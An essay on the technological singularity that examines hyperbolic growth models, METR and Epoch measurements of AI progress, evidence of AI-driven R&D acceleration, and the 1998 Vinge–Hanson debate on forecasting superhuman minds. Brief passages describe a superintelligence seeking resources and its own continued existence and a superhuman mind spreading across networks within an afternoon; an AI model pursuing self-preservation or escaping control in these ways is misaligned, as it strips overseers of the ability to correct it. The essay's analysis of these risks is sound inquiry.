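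Real quantities never reach the end of a hyperbola, because the last doublings become impossibly fast. With *e* = 1, a doubling takes 25 years divided by the current value of *x*, so by the time *x* has grown a thousandfold, it must double in nine days. If *x* were the number of people alive, the equation would become implausible much earlier. When the population was only 33 times its starting size, a year and a half before the supposed infinity, it would have to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity is best understood as the date by which the equation must have stopped being true, and it doesn't show what happens instead. Exponential growth also runs out of energy, materials or room eventually, but its formula can't be used to calculate a date by which it must stop.

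The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people underestimate how much a hyperbolic model assumes. His example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is Nick Bostrom's model of self-improving AI, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

### Real thresholds with nothing infinite in them

Carroll had long been sceptical of the technological singularity. He changed his mind somewhat after a lecture by Geoffrey West, a physicist who studies how cities and organisms scale. West showed a graph of propane's heat capacity, the heat needed to warm it by one degree. Heat capacity rises sharply towards infinity at the temperature of a *phase transition*, where a substance changes from one form to another.

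A quantity can become infinite in a process as ordinary as boiling water. As water is heated, its temperature rises to 100 °C, then stays constant while the water turns to steam. The heat needed per degree is then infinite, but only because a finite amount of heat produces no rise in temperature. The water still exists as steam, which has different properties, and physicists can describe it perfectly well.

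Carroll suggests, without offering a derivation, that a singularity in the data on human society might likewise signal a transition to a different stable way of living. He thinks the numbers, if taken seriously, point to such a shift in less than a hundred years, and that gene editing and synthetic biology may matter as much as AI. West himself expects societies to put off the singularity by innovating repeatedly, at an ever faster pace.

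The comparison to a phase transition counters one objection to the singularity, that nothing special can happen because infinities are impossible, but it gives little reason to expect a transition. Physicists know at what temperature water boils because they have boiled it many times and understand how its molecules interact. Human society has only one history to observe, and there is no agreement on which quantity corresponds to temperature. Carroll accepts that a forecast would need a theory of why the curves rise, and says he doesn't claim to understand West's.

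Kelly also believes in phase shifts, and thinks people can't notice one while it is happening. His example is the invention of language, which nobody could have remarked on at the time. That seems right for changes that take many generations, but not for all big changes. In August 1945, people understood within days that nuclear weapons had changed war.

Another kind of threshold, which lies in the strength of feedback, matters more for AI. An epidemic dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others on average and spreads if each infects 1.1. Nothing becomes infinite at 1.0, and the number of cases may look unremarkable on the day the average crosses it. One can find the threshold only by measuring how much each round adds to the next.

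### Population and output

Some quantities have grown hyperbolically for a time. The computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano corrected him in the comments, pointing out that world population growth had risen from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, 0.1% and finally 1%. Christiano said that almost every measure of human output had also grown faster than exponentially over the long run, though world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. The early figures are rough reconstructions, but a thousandfold rise in the growth rate is too large to be explained by bad data.

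There is also a plausible mechanism. More people have more ideas, some of those ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The bigger the population, the faster it grows, which means *e* is above zero.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. They put the day, Friday 13 November, in their paper's title. The world now has a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection of about 11 billion by 2100. In its 2024 revision, the UN projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

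The fit failed within about fifteen years of publication because families chose to have fewer children as they grew richer, not because people ran out of food or space. Extra output no longer produced extra people, and population growth is now slower than exponential. This precedent counts against extending other hyperbolas, because the curve had fitted centuries of data and stopped fitting with no visible ceiling. But the precedent is incomplete, since the feedback could return if output can buy researchers in another form, such as computer chips running AI.

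### Ideas get more expensive

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

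Computer chips are the most relevant case. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over that period only because the industry's research effort grew by about 7% a year to make up for the decline. With a fixed research effort, chips would have followed a curve more like the top row of the table. The falling productivity is hard to reconcile with the constant yield of knowledge that Kurzweil's equations assume.

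Thorstad thinks ideas would get harder to find for AI researchers too, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from who is looking for them. I think he is right about that, but the rate of progress also depends on the amount of research effort. If better AI adds enough effort, progress can speed up even as each idea gets harder to find.

Thorstad also argues that one slow step can limit the speed of a whole process. If engineers can endlessly speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of the time, but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Building chip factories and power stations seems likely to be one of those slow steps.

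Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. But whether growth is linear depends on the unit. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of AI ability that grew exponentially, but one appeared a year later.

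### AI in 2025 and 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their *task horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It determines length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

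METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did for models released from 2019 to March 2025. Since then the trend has looked steeper. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days for models since 2023. This could be a curve bending upward or a faster exponential replacing a slower one. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that it is probably a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

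Part of the speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because older models scored lower on the new tasks and recent ones scored higher.

The most recent part of the curve can't be read reliably. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the same model was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate but on or just below it at 80%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail.

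Critics also question what the measure means. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks AI could handle with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Performance on a benchmark can grow exponentially while the models' usefulness grows more slowly.

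The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In its September 2026 data, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth is linear, while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, though both measures cover much the same models. Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends partly on the unit. A sudden change of pace is more informative, and both measures show one at around the same time.

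The task horizon could even become infinite without any remarkable change in the model. Todd notes that many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because the planning and error-correction skills needed for a task that takes several weeks should also work for one that takes several months. A model that completed half the tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, but its abilities would still be finite. This would be a harmless mathematical singularity, like the one in the heat capacity of water at its boiling point.

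The newest evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the figure is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing used to train the models, doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

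Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump in early 2026 followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. But the result depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

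Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The acceleration is probably real, but one doubling of the pace isn't enough to identify a hyperbola. For that, the pace would have to keep rising as the models improve.

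### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback directly by asking whether a 1% improvement in AI algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, with the number of human researchers and the supply of computing held fixed. If it does, progress accelerates on its own. If the response is exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it is less, growth dies out. These cases correspond to *e* being positive, zero and negative in the earlier equation.

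In their rough calibration, algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research inputs have also been tripling. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch index. Since the last threefold gain took a tripling of research effort, the loop can keep itself going only if those 7 points triple research effort again. That requires roughly 15% more effective research for each point.

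The observed productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it is true, it comes to about 9% per point. Passing the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

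That 9% is an average, and the recent figure may be higher. In informal polls during METR's visit, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, a doubling should take about five points. If the newer model is less than five points better than Mythos 5, the polls, taken at face value, would put Anthropic over the threshold. METR treats them as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. Researchers who write code faster still have to wait for experiments to run, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

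Even a feedback loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls when the other process takes up nearly all the resources. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it is another form of Thorstad's bottleneck. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as fast.

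A METR experiment from July 2026 found signs of such limits. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster to train. The volunteers' work had cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain. Some AI models were better value than people, but only on budgets of up to $3,300 at most, and others achieved nothing. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made gains of about 1% and 1.5%.

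On a later visit to Anthropic, however, METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

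## Would minds smarter than ours make the future impossible to forecast?

Vernor Vinge's threshold doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. He placed it at the moment when minds smarter than any person take over the work of invention, and he expected forecasting to fail there even if every graph of progress ran smoothly through the date. He never numbered the steps of his reasoning, but his essays and interviews supply three premises:

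1. To forecast change, people have to model whoever makes it.
2. People cannot model minds much smarter than their own.
3. After the threshold, such minds make the change.

The *strong* conclusion is that people today can know nothing about the world after the threshold. Vinge drew it in *Singular Visionary*, Kelly's (1995) interview with him for *Wired*, and added that the closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals. The *weak* conclusion is only that progress will be harder to understand than it has been so far. People easily move from one to the other because they tend to express both by saying that nobody can see past the threshold.

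The physicist Michael Nielsen offered a definition of prediction that helps separate the strong conclusion from the weak one. To predict something is to give some possible futures better odds than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be certain of the result, but there were good grounds for giving Bill Clinton a very high chance of beating Bob Dole. By this standard, the strong conclusion is false if someone can justify lopsided odds about even one feature of the later world, while the weak one can survive many successful predictions.

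Nielsen was taking part in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. Conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one idea properly, so Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join a two-week discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. The most frequent objection was to Vinge's claim that nobody could know what superhuman minds would do, whereas he was used to critics who doubted that machines could ever match people.

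### Predicting from goals and from limits

Nick Bostrom disputed the first premise, arguing that we could predict the future from a superintelligence's goals. People will build the first superintelligence, or turn into it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will then let it make the world fit those values. He therefore suggested predicting the world after the singularity by finding out what the people likely to create the superintelligence want. Under his *track hypothesis*, each plausible set of values leads to its own end state, and once history is on one of these tracks, it continues to that end state. If several superintelligences compete instead, he expected economic rationality to make parts of their behaviour predictable.

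Bostrom saw some of the gaps himself. Someone who knew that a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most, or imagine what living there would feel like. The builders might also produce a mind whose only aim is to turn matter into park benches, though in 1998 he thought this would take a serious mistake. By *Superintelligence* (2014), he regarded giving a machine the intended values as a very hard problem, which makes the builders' wishes a much poorer guide to what it will do. But the book also offers a way to predict a superintelligence's behavior without knowing its goal. Resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence will probably seek both.

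Nielsen started from limits that apply to every mind. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so physicists conclude that faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible, even for a superintelligence. New limits can also be found in old theories. In 1982 two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states.

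Computer science sets a different kind of limit. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. The work grows so fast with the length of the description that he thought even modest cases could not be solved in practice. He said this difficulty had been proved for quantum computers as well as ordinary ones, but the quantum part is still a conjecture, though a widely believed one.

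These limits rule out some outcomes but don't help much in predicting what will happen. Nielsen admitted that he wasn't sure how far people could predict later social, political and economic institutions, which forecasters struggle to do even now. Still, if the physics holds, "nobody will send messages faster than light" is a sound forecast about the world after the threshold, whoever lives in it. That is enough to refute the strong conclusion, taken literally. Vinge had once suggested that, after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody can attain.

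### The stronger chess player

Yudkowsky later used chess to show what a weaker mind can and cannot predict about a stronger one. If you could predict exactly where a much stronger player would move, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. So you can't predict the exact moves, but you can still predict with great confidence that the stronger player will beat you.

The result of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points above her opponent should take about 99% of the available points. If the opponent has a 50% chance of guessing each of her moves, and the guesses are independent, his chance of guessing all her moves in a forty-move game is about one in a trillion. A wider gap in strength makes the result easier to predict but the moves harder.

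Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state, in which we are less confident about what a smarter agent will do but more confident about the outcome it will reach. This differs from ordinary unpredictability, since a player who picks moves at random is also hard to predict move by move but will lose.

The first premise is therefore too strong. A forecaster who knows an agent's goal and ability may not need a model of its thinking. But in chess we know the rules and that the player wants to checkmate, and thousands of earlier games show how strong she is. Forecasters may lack this kind of information about the world after the threshold. If a programmer had secretly set a chess engine to lose as quickly as possible, a confident forecast that it would win would be wrong nearly every time. A weak player watching two equally strong ones has no idea who will win, and we might be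 in the same position in a world with several rival superintelligences.

A correct forecast of the result can still leave out what people care about. Someone who knows that White will win a chess game can't say which pieces will be left on the board, and people might be more like the pieces than the players. The prediction that a superintelligence will probably get what it wants is informative, but it isn't enough to determine whether anyone will survive.

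### Tomorrow's knowledge

A much older reason to doubt long-range forecasts doesn't depend on superhuman minds. At the front of *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know later. So nobody can predict the course of history, at least to the extent that new knowledge will influence it.

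The second step is the important one. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results, because by the time it has worked them out it already has them. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. A man predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes one, and the prediction fails because he has just invented the wheel.

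If Popper is right, forecasters have always faced something like Vinge's opaque wall. A chemist in 1850 could not have described the transistor, though ordinary humans later invented it. The weak conclusion then requires much less than Vinge's three premises. If new knowledge arrives faster and changes daily life sooner, people can't forecast as far ahead, even if nobody builds a mind smarter than a human's. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, goes further and claims that nobody can even list the possibilities in advance.

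Popper's argument applies only to the content of a discovery. People can often predict that a discovery will come, or roughly what it will cost, without knowing what it is. Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing is one such forecast. Someone could in principle have extended it from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits without knowing how either worked. Popper also allowed conditional social predictions, such as an economist's forecast that a shortage will follow if a government caps a price.

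The other limit is that a more capable predictor may foresee results that a less capable one can't foresee for itself. A good teacher knows what her students will discover next week. Superhuman minds could likewise forecast human science rather well, because they might already have made the same discoveries, while people could not forecast theirs. Popper's argument applies to both, but Vinge adds this asymmetry between them.

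### What a goldfish can't do

Vinge defended the second premise mostly by comparing people with animals. In a 2008 interview with Orban, published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing. He told Reason magazine that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

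Hanson thought the comparison assumed a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can make any sense of another that stands well above it. He thought it mattered more whether a mind can handle abstract ideas at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express an enormous range of claims, and restricted ones. People have general minds in this sense, unlike goldfish. He pointed out that even some really stupid computer programs can understand almost anything if somebody explains it in enough detail. The mailing-list post *Incomprehensible Minds* proposes using knowledge of human, animal and computer minds to imagine a zoo of possible minds, then asking when somebody might be able to build each kind and which kinds would win out.

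Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar argument. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough memory and time, and people with pencil and paper seem able to act as universal computers. A superhuman mind might therefore differ from a human one as a new processor differs from an old one. Sullivan saw no evidence for a gap like that between a computer and a wristwatch. A superhuman mind might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as we find counting, but he argued that a person with enough time and patience could still follow its further discoveries, though he added that if he was wrong he might never know it.

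But "enough time" can be very long. Suppose a chess engine examines ten million positions a second. A person who checked one position a minute, day and night, would need nineteen years to reproduce one second of its search. She could understand every step and still be unable to predict the engine's next move. Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that people can comprehend smarter minds, but forecasting requires comprehending them before the event. The second premise looks much stronger if it is limited to the claim that people cannot model such minds *in time*.

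Vinge's 1993 essay separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that differs from ours in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Hanson could reply that the dog would fail because it lacks the general reasoning ability that humans have. Vinge was betting that human thought has a similar limit, which other minds could exceed. Nobody has shown that this limit exists, and it's hard to see what evidence a person could have against it.

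*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), a collection of mailing-list posts, takes the animal comparison more literally. Hal Finney, a software developer, argued that even insects cope with us better than the comparison suggests. They have no understanding, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that covers people tolerably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off us very successfully. Finney thought we might similarly predict some of what superhuman minds do without coming close to following their thoughts.

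This is a good reply to the strong conclusion, but the butterfly's model works only for things that large animals have done for millions of years. It doesn't cover what people have recently started to do, such as spraying a field or building a car park on it. Similarly, dodos had an adequate model of their island until sailors arrived. Such partial models seem to fail exactly where a much smarter animal changes something, and forecasters want to predict those changes.

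Hanson and Sullivan had a better example in human organisations, which already understand things that no single member does. No individual has complete knowledge of a Boeing 747, and Sullivan noted that a chief executive's decisions draw on more analysis than any mind could do alone. Hanson saw no limit to how complicated a system humanity as a whole could manage. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity has already happened. Economists forecast what large firms will do with some success, helped by knowing that people run them and that most are run for profit. They might lose both advantages when forecasting what minds smarter than ours will do.

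### Checking a proof that nobody can predict

Mathematics now provides a test case of sorts. AI models can write proofs, some of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so a mathematician can run it without knowing that. She still has to read the definitions and the final statement to make sure that Lean has checked the theorem she cares about.

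People can know that a piece of work is right without being able to model whoever produced it, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. The same is true of many puzzles and engineering problems. This is encouraging for Vinge's opponents. If smarter minds present their results in a form that people can check, people may keep up with what those minds have established, even after they can no longer follow how those minds think.

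Proof checking doesn't help much with forecasting. A checker can only verify a proof that already exists, and anyone who wanted to predict the contents of a new proof would have to do the mathematics first, which is Popper's point again. Few fields outside mathematics and programming have proof checkers, and no program can certify that a new drug or a new form of government will turn out well. The case is also a weak test of the second premise, because a model that writes good proofs is not necessarily much smarter than us in general.

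### Vinge's retreat

In 1998, Vinge conceded to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels in a general way. He still had an intuition against it, partly because he expected superhuman minds to resemble networks of computers. But he said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible.

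In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be much deeper than a person's, with vastly more unconscious activity beneath it. Human consciousness, too, is probably a small part of what goes on in a human head. Such a mind would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could understand it about as well as they understand a gifted colleague, knowing what it is trying to do but not where its ideas come from.

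Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson replied that this was hard to object to. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he noted that Vinge still liked the word.

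Hanson then argued that their real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that if their descendants survive for another billion years and keep improving their technology, the result will be very hard to imagine. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machine, because he thought better simulation speeds up progress. Natural selection can test a design only through organisms that live or die with it. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines that run simulations faster still should speed up progress again.

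Hanson objected that progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became enormously faster over the last century without much effect on the overall rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to make a difference. His answer has held up fairly well for AI research, which METR's figures suggest AI has recently helped speed up. It hasn't yet been confirmed for the world economy, which is closer to what Hanson meant.

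When Vinge restated his two claims on 16 September, Hanson gave up on the exercise. He wrote that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhuman minds, and that Vinge's opinions about speed were not part of the concept. This was a little unfair, since Vinge had given a reason for expecting speed, but it shows how much weaker Vinge's claim had become. Hanson had granted at the start that new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken the fog" in front of forecasters. Once Vinge claimed no more than that, they disagreed only about how much harder forecasting would become.

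The retreat also didn't last. In a later interview with Blaschke, Vinge called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". In the slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) described it as intrinsically *less* knowable or predictable than what came before, which is the weak claim again. In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. He seems to have thought the strong claim was probably true but that he could defend only the weak one.

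### Who would be making the changes?

The third premise requires superhuman minds to exist and soon do most of what changes the world. The philosopher Max More doubted that they would have so much effect so quickly. He argued that a mind that thinks far faster than people still has to run experiments and wait for the results. It also needs money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines that move more slowly. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which superintelligences would join the economy and speed it up somewhat.

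Nielsen questioned whether very intelligent machines would take over every part of human life, since they might lack the inclination or the ability. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Either people or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means, and they coexist because they mostly need different things. If superintelligences settled in some niche that people don't use, human life would remain as predictable as it was before.

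Vinge liked the bacteria comparison and agreed that people and superhumans could plausibly share the same territory. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but added that this might unfortunately still leave us with the second- and third-rate ones. He disagreed with the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who thought that people who went through the singularity would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure before long.

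Vinge's best answer to Nielsen is in his 1993 essay, where he argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that anyone who refuses it leaves it to a competitor. On this account, people will hand over work to superhuman machines because the machines do it better, even if the machines don't want power. But people will presumably tell the machines what they want done, and a forecaster who knows this again has the advantage of the chess spectator who knows that White is trying to win. That advantage lasts only as long as the machines keep to the goals they are given.

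Forecasting also depends heavily on how long the handover takes. If it takes decades, forecasters can watch increasingly capable minds at work and build up the kind of record that makes chess ratings possible, but if it takes a weekend, they have nothing to go on. In his September 1998 message, one of the posts that Finney and colleagues wrote for the list, Vinge called betting on the matter "really foolish" but still ranked the outcomes he would bet on. He put a very fast transition first and no singularity at all second, the latter because engineers never learn to manage the complexity of their own systems.

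Ten years later he pointed to the Slammer worm, malicious software that, by his recollection, had taken about twenty minutes to spread to nearly every computer it could reach. He suggested that a superhuman mind on a network might rise in an afternoon. The worm shows how quickly software can spread through existing machines, but it didn't have to design or build anything, so it doesn't answer More's objection about experiments and institutions.

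### Where is the horizon, and for whom?

Kurzweil was more confident than Vinge that people could forecast life after the singularity. In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, he wrote that seeing past a black hole's event horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". Black holes probably give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which may carry information about what is inside. People can also use their intelligence to infer what lies beyond the horizon, and Kurzweil thought they could make meaningful statements about life after the singularity in the same way.

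Hawking radiation has no counterpart in forecasting, since nothing reaches us from 2045. Even in physics, "difficult" understates the problem, because a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take roughly 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate.

Inference is the more serious reason. Physicists can infer what happens inside a black hole because general relativity holds on both sides of the horizon. A forecaster who wants to do the same for the singularity needs a theory that holds before and after it. Nielsen's limits from physics and computing are good candidates. Kurzweil's price curve is a much worse one because it reflects what human engineers and customers did, and he expects machines to take over from them.

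Kurzweil also wrote that densities at an event horizon are large enough to make it hard to see past, but they need not be. The average density inside the horizon of a black hole of a billion solar masses is far lower than that of water, and a traveller could cross the horizon without noticing. The roboticist Hans Moravec made much the same point about the singularity when he and Vinge met at an AI conference in 1982. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec thought the transition would be smooth for a participant, and he intended to "ride that curve" and understand what was going on the whole way.

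The traveller can never send a message back once she has crossed the horizon, but minds that have gone ahead of the rest of humanity still can, just as a mathematician can explain a proof to someone who couldn't have found it. They might choose not to, but no law of physics prevents them.

Alexander Chislenko preferred the term *Concept Horizon* to "singularity" because it refers to an observer. Such a horizon has many possible points of entry, and its position keeps shifting. He doubted that development would speed up infinitely or break with the past at any single moment. He thought civilisation had already become unpredictable to most people, since they had never tried to understand where it was going. Large research organisations, however, might keep improving their models of the whole system and predict it more accurately than anyone before them.

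Michael Lorrey, a member of the mailing list, reached a similar view from Vinge's fiction. He argued that as people approach the point that now seems incomprehensible, their intelligence grows and they can see further ahead, so the singularity always remains in the future. Kelly later reached the same conclusion from the shape of exponential curves rather than from changes in the observer.

Whether the forecasting horizon shrinks depends on how fast the world changes and how fast forecasters improve. If change comes twice as fast and forecasters get no better, a ten-year horizon shrinks to five. If better tools let them foresee twice as much change, it stays at ten. The horizon can shrink for some people while staying the same for others, which the idea of a single date beyond which nobody can forecast leaves out.

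Vinge accepted that somebody who becomes more than human would see a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", partly because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and partly because a horizon implies that the person who arrives is the same one who set out. A child grows from an embryo, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has merely come to see further. In 1995 he had suggested another image to Kelly. If you pour a thimble of indigo dye into a bath, the water is still quite blue. If you then pour the bath into a swimming pool, you can see a little of the colour, but it is no longer visible by the time it reaches the Atlantic Ocean.

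This is a serious worry about what it would mean to survive such a change, but it misses Chislenko's point about forecasting, because a later mind can make good forecasts whether or not it counts as the same person. Still, the ability of later minds to forecast further ahead is not much help to people who have to decide now whether to create them.

### A reason to steer

Bostrom argued that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in one way rather than another, because they could not anticipate the consequences of their actions. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped a great many capable people from thinking beyond a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans were scolding those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

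Vinge did not quite do so, but he said that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition is slow, it is "a matter of life and death" that people speculate about them. He had already written in 1993 that people are free to set the initial conditions for the singularity, as they might with an avalanche, although it may not be clear which nudge is right.

A belief can be paralysing and still be true, so Bostrom's point doesn't refute the strong conclusion, but it does show how few people act as though they accept it. Vinge, for example, hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer than a fast one, which is a forecast about what happens after the singularity.

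## What does it mean to call the change an explosion of novelty?

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about how much people can know about the world after the singularity, but both describe a single transition that the whole world goes through. Other writers doubt this and expect change to branch in many directions. "Novelty explosion" is a convenient name for their view, though hardly any of them use it.

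Inside the event horizon of a black hole, a traveller will reach the singularity whichever way she fires her engines. In an explosion, the fragments start together and move apart. Someone on one fragment sees the nearby fragments well and the distant ones poorly, but no event horizon hides them from her.

To describe history as an explosion of novelty is to make three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that the number of different kinds of things multiplies. A thousand copies of a machine don't count towards this because they add no new kind.

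Calling the change an explosion of novelty also means that it has no single path or date. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but programs did not beat the best Go players until 2016. If machines overtake people one field at a time over several decades, no particular day counts as the day they did it.

The remaining claim is that forecasts lose detail gradually, with no date past which a forecaster can predict nothing. If each year can go one of two ways, there are about a thousand possible histories after ten years and about a million after twenty.

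The explosion metaphor is also imperfect, because a bomb doesn't create new kinds of things and its fragments soon slow down. A branching tree would be a closer metaphor, since each new kind of thing makes further kinds possible. Stuart Kauffman calls everything within one step of what already exists the *adjacent possible*.

### Good's explosion and other explosions

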